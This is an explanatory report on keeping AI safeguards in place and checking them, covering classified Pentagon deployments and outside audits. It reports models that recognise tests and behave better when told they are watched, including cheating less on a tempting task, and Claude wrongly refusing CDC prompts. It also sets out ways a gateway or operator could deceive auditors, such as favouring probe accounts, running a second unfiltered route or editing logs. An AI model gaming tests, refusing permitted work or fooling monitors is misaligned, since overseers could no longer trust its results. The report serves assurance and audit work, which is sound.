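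Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that it tends to hide the knowledge instead. Even when the removal works, a capable model can regain the knowledge from text in its prompt. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so the model has less hidden knowledge to recover. Filtering should last longer than a refusal, but it suits only dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. Filtering out documents about weapons would not stop the shop's assistant from writing violent replies.

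Few developers publish evidence on this kind of persistence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. The paper adds that few tools exist for such tests.

An assurance case can still make a limited claim about a trained refusal, such as that the refusal rate stays above 95% after any fine-tuning on up to 10,000 of the shop's own customer conversations. Tests at that limit by someone other than the safeguard's designer could support this claim. Current evidence does not support a claim that the refusal will persist if the operator can train the model for any purpose and for as long as it likes.

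### Systems that recognise a test

A system that behaves well only while being tested could pass every test described so far. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

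Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by measuring exhaust from cars driven on ordinary roads. Comparing the cars' software with its approved baseline would not have exposed it, because the cars ran the same software in both settings.

An AI service could contain similar code. For example, the shop's gateway might use a threshold of 0.5 for the auditor's account and 0.9 for everyone else. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise their one-letter probes and answer only those consistently. A provider can also obstruct testers unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through the reseller OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests by that route.

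An AI model may recognise a test without anyone writing code to detect it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

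Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". The effects may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly says whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

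A small experiment suggests that a model can look safer when its prompt says it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 worked on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

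Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its score, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised the score and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. A model may therefore respond more to its guess about what the tester wants than to knowing that it is being tested.

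If the model recognises the shop's 60 probes as a test and declines to write anything violent, the filter receives nothing to block. No violent reply gets through, so the run passes even if someone has deleted the filter. The auditor should therefore ask how many probes the filter blocked, and treat a run with too few as void. The markers avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the model writes, though a gateway designed to deceive the auditor could still recognise them.

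Some developers have stopped relying on tests that the model recognises. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from one set of extreme scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that the scenarios seemed like tests, so the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

The shop can make its probes harder to recognise by adapting real customers' messages and sending them from ordinary accounts at irregular times. It can also measure the system in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did. If the system sends 14,400 replies a day and one in 1,000 is violent, the filter should block about 14 a day. A day with no blocked replies would be a clear warning, unless the model had changed or customers had stopped asking about violent subjects. But a drop from 14 to 10 could easily be chance.

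The shop could check what customers receive by having a separate classifier score 1,000 replies a day, chosen at random after they leave the gateway. The sample would contain a violent reply about once in 100 days with the filter working, and on 63% of days without it. The gateway cannot treat the sampled replies differently, because nobody chooses them until they have gone out. But someone has to read or process customers' conversations, and an outside auditor has to trust whoever draws the sample.

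## Who can change the safety settings of AI models on classified networks?

A classified network is a separate set of computers for secret information, and only people with security clearances may use it. An outside auditor therefore can't test a model there from an ordinary customer account, as they could with the online shop's filter. Even the company that built the model may be unable to see how it is used there.

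Most of the public evidence on who controls safeguards on classified networks concerns the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the department signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", so companies could no longer forbid uses that the law allows.

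OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each made a different arrangement, and the type of evidence for each also differs. OpenAI published its own account and some passages from its contract. Details of Google's deal come from press reports. Anthropic described its arrangement in court, where a judge found the main facts undisputed.

### OpenAI keeps control of its safeguards

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company's models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of safeguards that OpenAI operates. The company keeps "full discretion" over these safeguards, and it runs and updates classifiers to check that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also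 involved.

If this account is accurate, the Pentagon cannot loosen a filter by itself. But the contract passages that OpenAI quotes cover permitted uses, not the safety stack or who may change it. They allow "all lawful purposes". They forbid using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, a condition that OpenAI's red line does not have.

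OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy would not weaken these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published text dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023 but gives no date for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control. A reviewer could record the missing date as a defeater.

On 2 March OpenAI added a passage barring intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through purchased personal data. A classifier could flag a request to track someone, but it might not be able to tell whether that person is American, so it might miss violations even if it stays in place. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

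### Google reportedly adjusts its filters on request

Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that the Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "all lawful use", including in classified settings. A source familiar with the deal confirmed this to Axios. Another publication, The Information, reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

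Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage". A Google spokesperson said the company still supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

Under such a term, someone could weaken a filter with full authorisation. Whether this is safe depends on details that are not public, such as whether Google can refuse a request, whether any settings are off limits, and who tests the system afterwards. If Google must accept every request, the change procedure provides no protection.

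### Anthropic cannot reach the deployed model

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in April, states that once the company's Claude model is running in the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic cannot see how people use it and has no way to alter it or shut it down. The company says it has "no back door or remote kill switch". The Pentagon grants access to any Anthropic engineers who work on a deployed model and oversees their work.

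A second court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, examined these claims. According to its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government offered no evidence against them. The deployed model is static, and Anthropic can change it only by training a replacement. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

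The court also described Claude's safeguards. The commercial version has filters that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

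This is good evidence that the provider will not secretly alter the running model, but it doesn't show that the operator keeps every safeguard in place, because the Pentagon or a contractor might change the system prompt or give the model new tools without altering the weights.

OpenAI says other AI companies have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. The court's description of Claude Gov partly matches this claim, although Claude's training is also a safeguard. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Settling this disagreement would require test results from the deployed systems.

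The table compares the public evidence for each arrangement with the seven claims that a persistence argument needs.

| Claim | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline is complete | No public evidence | No public evidence | The Pentagon tests each model, but no full list of settings is public |
| The running system matches it | OpenAI's access should let it check | No public evidence | Yes for the weights, unknown for other settings |
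| Everything passes through the control | Implied by OpenAI's account | No public evidence | The monitor cannot block anything |
| Only authorised parties can change it | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, reportedly at the government's request | Anthropic cannot, but limits on the Pentagon are unknown |
| Someone notices other changes | Plausible, as OpenAI runs the safeguards | No public evidence | Anthropic would not |
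| The system then responds safely | No public evidence beyond the right to end the contract | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| The change procedure can refuse | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Unknown | The Pentagon approves new models, by unknown criteria |

### The government's fear of a vendor that interferes

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations can use a tool. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes Hegseth's January memo, which called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In early March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and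 the Pentagon ordered its components to remove Claude within 180 days.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, wrote the memo that justified the decision. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He later said that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Anthropic denies seeking any role in approving operations.

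Michael's concerns grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to media accounts in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

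Unwanted refusals do happen. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence. Still, a user who urgently needs an answer doesn't get it, whatever the reason for the refusal.

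The operator therefore needs its own persistence claim, that the model will keep working as evaluated unless the operator approves a change. Suppose a military unit uses a model to translate intercepted radio messages, and the provider tightens its weapons classifier overnight. The stricter classifier might then block any message that mentions a missile, which would be harmful drift for the unit.

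A static copy like Anthropic's protects the unit from such a change. OpenAI's arrangement seems to offer less protection because OpenAI can update its classifiers while the system is in use. Based on public evidence, the Pentagon has let OpenAI keep more technical control after deployment than Anthropic ever had.

In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, partly explained the difference by suggesting that the main issue was trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". But trust can change after a contract begins. A technical alternative would be to require signatures from both the provider and the operator before any safety setting changes. A dispute could then delay an urgent repair, so the two would need to agree on emergency rules in advance.

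### Two courts reach different conclusions

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had used two laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside the designation under the law that covers the risk of sabotage by an "adversary". Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, and had not explained in its records why the Pentagon's own tests would fail to catch hidden biases or a change in behaviour.

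Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government's position, disagreed. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". But Anthropic's control was contractual, and the company could not enforce it on the deployed model.

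The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the designation under a broader 2018 law. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the idea of a kill switch and asked about the models the Pentagon would need next. He said that AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today".

On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the majority said the Pentagon could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber". The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from following government users' requests (Stanciuc,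 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The California court's findings about Claude therefore don't settle the concern about future versions. The Pentagon's tests of each replacement can provide some evidence, though a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had not meant the 2018 law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same designation. An assurance case that relies on a provider to refuse unsafe changes should list this pressure as a defeater. OpenAI may have full discretion over its safety stack, but it could lose its defence business if it used that discretion to refuse changes.

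On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court's ruling left the designation under the 2018 law in place, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work despite Anthropic's win in California.

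### The disputed "minimal refusal rates" document

The news site The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's AI contracts. One document it received, a version of an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 agreement, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed a version of that amendment on 6 February 2026.

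OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in the final contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the document appears to be an earlier draft and that the company rejected the wording. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

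The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one but gave no date. The Intercept discloses in its report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

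The document is reasonable evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply them. The final contract could settle this, but the government has blacked out the relevant text. An amendment dated 27 February, which covers classified networks, has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models" with no legible text beneath it.

The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", also fully redacted, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The section might support or limit OpenAI's claims about its safety stack. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies' agreements lack one, because The Intercept was still waiting for the agreements that cover classified networks.

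Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". Regardless of the final contract's terms, she also objected to private companies deciding matters in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", such as targeting recommendations or the limits on a state's military use of AI.

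Her first criticism may be right, but a low refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. Suppose users send 1,000 requests, ten of which cross a red line. A model that refuses exactly those ten has a refusal rate of 1%, and so does a model that grants all ten and mistakenly refuses ten harmless requests. A contract or an assurance case should therefore set separate targets for forbidden and permitted requests.

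Khlaaf's second criticism applies most directly to OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company says it has the final say on safeguards. The appeals court's majority likewise wrote that the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks. But giving the state full control would not address the first criticism, since the state could remove the safeguards itself. Khlaaf favours independent assessment of the risks over relying on the companies' word.

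### A procurement clause that treated filters and weights differently

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many federal agencies, faced the same question in its own purchasing. Its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

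The draft added that this did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would apparently have had to turn off a filter that enforced the vendor's own policy, but could have kept a refusal the model learned in training. A government employee might not be able to tell the two apart. The draft gave trained refusals more protection than configuration-based controls, regardless of which worked better.

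After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a revised version of its proposed clause on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on refusals and the "any lawful" licence. Under the revision, the government's licence covers only the work defined in the contract and the features that the vendor sells commercially.

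The June version is stricter in one respect. Contractors must "ensure" that a system is truthful and does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogma", whereas the March draft required only commercial efforts. The new text lists system prompts and other configuration choices as ways a vendor might introduce such bias. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to check their providers' safety policies for possible conflicts with this rule. Comments on the proposal were due by 3 August.

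Both versions also require vendors to report some changes. Under the March draft, a contractor had seven days to tell the government about a change that weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use or the quality of answers. The June version keeps a seven-day limit for changes that may raise safety concerns, and requires 30 days' warning before a planned model replacement. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so an agency could use a weakened system for more than a week before hearing about it. The notices go only to the government, so an outside reviewer would not learn from them that an agency had asked a vendor to loosen a filter.

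## What evidence can stand in for independent inspection?

Suppose the provider of the shop's filter also sells it to a government agency, which runs it on an isolated, classified network. The agency's assurance case, like the shop's, depends on a violence threshold of 0.5. An outside auditor wants to check that the filter is still active, but the agency won't let the auditor in. The auditor has to judge the case on whatever evidence the agency and the provider are willing to provide.

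### Three reasons for refusing access

Secrecy laws bar people without a security clearance from seeing the system, whatever the agency's staff would prefer. A reviewer with a clearance can see it but usually can't publish what they saw.

Companies set their own rules on commercial confidentiality, so they can relax them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies considering a merger already show their secrets to "clean teams", whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Companies have some reason to fear leaks, though. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing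 sensitive.

A technically isolated network has no connection to the outside, so even a reviewer with a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement can't query the filter from their own office. Results that leave the network on a disk may be days old.

These obstacles often occur separately. The shop's cloud system is confidential but neither secret nor isolated, and a chemical plant's safety controller may be isolated without being secret. A clearance doesn't solve the problem of isolation, nor does a nondisclosure agreement permit access to secrets, so the auditor should ask which obstacle applies to each item. For example, the names of the agency's administrators may be secret, while the number of replies the filter blocked last month may only be awkward to export.

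### Seven substitutes

The easiest substitute to obtain is a signed statement that the filter has been active at a setting of 0.5 since January. The statement establishes who is accountable if the claim is false, and it is stronger evidence if the signatory explains how they checked. Even an honest signatory may have relied on a settings page that doesn't match the configuration the gateway loaded.

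A contract term, such as a duty to keep the filter on, establishes what the parties promised and the consequences of a breach, but it is not evidence of what the agency did. The term is more useful if it also requires the agency to deliver specified evidence every month, because the auditor can then see when a delivery is missing.

Internal logs can show the history of a setting, including changes that someone later reversed. But an administrator could delete an entry or change the filter in a way the log doesn't record. If the agency gives the auditor a hash of the log every day, the auditor can detect later deletions, though not entries that were false from the start.

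A cleared or embedded reviewer can follow up an odd answer and look in places that nobody thought to list. Such a reviewer is more likely than any document to uncover a second, unfiltered route to the model. Staff could still steer the reviewer away from a problem, and outsiders see only the reviewer's conclusion.

The auditor can run far more tests on an identical copy than the agency would tolerate on a live system. These tests show what the filter does with the approved settings, but not which settings the agency is running. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a test configuration as a proxy for the deployed system without establishing that the two match.

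Attested measurements can establish that match at the moment the hardware signs them. Continuous monitoring can cover the whole period, provided it reads the settings in memory and counts the replies that pass through the filter. But if its results leave the isolated network only once a week, the auditor may learn of a failure several days after the agency does.

| Substitute | Who could falsify it | Would anyone notice? |
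|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The signatory, or whoever briefed them | Probably only after an incident or a leak |
| Contract term | Nobody needs to, since a party can simply break it | Only if someone has the right to check |
| Internal logs | Administrators who can edit or avoid the log | Deletions, if the auditor holds earlier hashes |
| Cleared or embedded reviewer | The reviewer, or staff who choose what to show | Perhaps, if a second reviewer repeats the work |
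| Tests on a copy | Whoever builds the copy | Yes, if the auditor also has measurements of the running system |
| Attested measurements | The chip's maker, someone who can break the chip, or whoever supplies the approved values | Wrong approved values, if they are public; a broken chip, probably not |
| Continuous monitoring | Whoever controls the monitor or exports its results | Missing reports, yes; plausible false ones, rarely |

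Combining substitutes for inspection helps most when different people would have to falsify them. Suppose a clean log and a clean test report are each ten times as likely if the filter is active as if it isn't. Together they are 100 times as likely if the two are independent, but only about ten times as likely if one administrator writes the log and also builds the copy used for the test.

### What to hand over when access is refused

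*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers let trusted reviewers run their own tests and watch how the controls behave in practice. Where that isn't possible, it sets out a minimum package:

- detailed descriptions of the system and its deployment
- diagrams of the architecture or control structure
- representative run logs
- outputs from monitors
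- examples of failures or near misses
- evidence that the relevant controls actually operated in the setting the case is about

The last item is the most important evidence of persistence. The provider could assemble much of the rest from its own laboratory, where the filter works perfectly, without learning anything about the agency's network. Only the agency can show that the filter operated on its network. It could export dated results for the two marker replies from every gateway, along with the number of replies blocked each day. If a jump in that number might reveal a military operation, the agency could report only whether the number stayed within an agreed range.

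According to the review, developers may need to withhold some details, such as infrastructure layouts, how monitors work and deployment-specific security configurations. If they do, they should state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. This is especially important for a filter that someone can switch off, because the security configuration may be most of the evidence.

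A redaction that followed the rule might read: "The claim that only authorised people can change the filter depends on a list of nine accounts. We have withheld the list because it would help an attacker. A cleared reviewer compared it with the running system on 3 June." A reader couldn't check the list but would know which claim fails if the list is wrong. If the assurance case left out the list without a note like this, the reader wouldn't know that the claim depended on it.

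Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A legal ban on showing classified material would presumably count as adequate justification. In that case the auditor shouldn't treat the refusal as evidence against the company, but the company's claim still lacks support.

### Black-box tests and very rare failures

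In black-box testing, the auditor sends prompts and reads replies without seeing inside the system. According to the review of DeepMind's case, systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. No known method can demonstrate a probability that low through black-box testing alone, even for conventional systems.

Part of the difficulty is the number of tests required. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support the shop's claim that its filter misses at most one violent reply in 100, the auditor needs about 300 violent replies, all of them blocked. A limit of one in a billion would take three billion tests, or about 570 years at the shop's 14,400 replies a day.

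A computer could generate the replies much faster. At 12 cents per 100,000 tokens, the price given earlier for a small model on an ordinary GPU, three billion replies of 200 tokens would cost about $720,000. But another classifier would have to judge them, and it might miss the same things the filter misses. The prompts would also have to resemble those that users will send in future, and nobody can guarantee that they would.

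Black-box tests are much better at revealing that a filter has been removed than at proving that it will never miss a catastrophic request. To prove that it will never miss one, the auditor also needs evidence about the design, such as network rules that leave only one route to the model.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an outside audit provides. They designed the levels for developers of "frontier" AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and the two 2027 dates assume significant investment.

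| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts and replies, a switch for the filters, some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, safety cases, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
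| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or an unknown attack on well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

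They recommend that frontier developers in general start with AAL-1 audits and that the most advanced companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

Suppose a developer claims that a filter on its public chatbot is still active. At AAL-1, the auditor could switch the filter off and on in a test account and confirm that it blocks violent replies, but would rely on the company's statement that customers get the same settings. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 with roughly this access. It had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview.

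An AAL-2 auditor would check that the system under examination is the one customers use, read records of changes, and interview the engineers who made them. This would probably expose a forgotten override, but it could miss an exemption for one customer outside the sample. At AAL-3, automated monitoring would report a change to the filter, and the certification would be downgraded pending review. A skilled enough cheat could still tamper with the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to catch such tampering, as well as hidden copies of a system that run without safeguards.

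AAL-1 alone can't support a claim about persistence, because such a claim covers a period of time and conclusions at that level "have a short half-life", according to Brundage and colleagues. AAL-4 also has a weak point, as the newly found flaws in widely used cryptography show.

The levels also grade audits of a developer, whereas the agency in the example runs the filter itself. Even an AAL-3 audit of the provider might not reveal that the agency had removed the filter, unless the auditor's authority extended to the agency's network. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and might require security clearances.

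### Checking a warhead without seeing it

AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control, where inspectors face a harder version of the auditor's problem. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead, and inspectors need to confirm that the object in a closed container is one. They could measure its radiation to confirm that it contains plutonium, but a full measurement could also reveal design secrets. The host country can't share those secrets, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

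The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began working on this problem together in 2007. They developed an "information barrier", a radiation detector connected to electronics that analyse the measurement. The device keeps the detailed measurement inside and displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light. A green light means that the object has the agreed properties, such as plutonium with the mix of isotopes found in weapons.

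The host has to trust the device to leak no information, and the inspector has to trust it to give accurate results. Neither would readily accept a device the other had built alone, so British and Norwegian specialists designed it jointly and kept it simple enough for both sides to examine. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the hosts with a warhead and British specialists playing the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

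Joint design doesn't stop the host from tampering with the device later. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. If the host rigged one of ten devices, there would be a one in ten chance that the inspectors used it. If they dismantled the other nine, the rigged device would otherwise be among those they took apart. The host keeps the device that measured the warhead, because it may still contain secret data.

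The agency and the auditor could try something similar. They could jointly design a verifier that stays inside the isolated network, checks every gateway and displays only whether the settings match the approved baseline. But software differs from a warhead in several ways that make the method weaker:

- **Speed of change:** Inspectors can seal a warhead's container and check the seal months later. An administrator can change a threshold and restore it within seconds, so one green light says little about the rest of the day.
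- **Copying:** The agency can cheaply run one gateway for the verifier and another, without the filter, for its users. A convincing second warhead is much harder to make.
- **Imitation:** A warhead's radiation comes from the material itself. A server's report is data that any other computer could send, unless protected hardware signs it.
- **Examining the instrument:** Specialists can take apart a simple detector. A modern processor has billions of components, and a close examination may destroy it.

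Software has one advantage over warheads, because a hash can identify an exact configuration without revealing it. The two countries had to agree on which physical properties would count as evidence of a warhead, and another object might share those properties.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside reviews of AI developers currently depend more on trusted people than on trusted instruments. The best public example is about the pace of Anthropic's research, not its filters, but it shows what happens when a reviewer can see evidence that readers can't.

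*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could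 and could not discuss.

This largely follows the rule that developers should declare and explain redactions, but it doesn't let readers check the conclusion. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the public scores couldn't rule out a very small acceleration. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

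By November METR had a clearer right to describe what was missing than in its earlier work, but more was withheld from readers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) noted in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

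Confidential access still revealed information that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", but according to Brinsa, the private version added that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A cleared reviewer could similarly compare an agency's public statement about a filter with its internal records and report any discrepancy without publishing the records.

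### Whether the public can trust a confidential review

More such reviews are likely. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Using company equipment makes leaks less likely, but it could also let Anthropic see what the reviewers examine. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend test environments that the audited company can't observe.

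Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Standards for such work were still at an early stage in January, according to Brundage and colleagues, so the pledge alone doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. An auditor would also need the government's permission to check a filter on a classified network.

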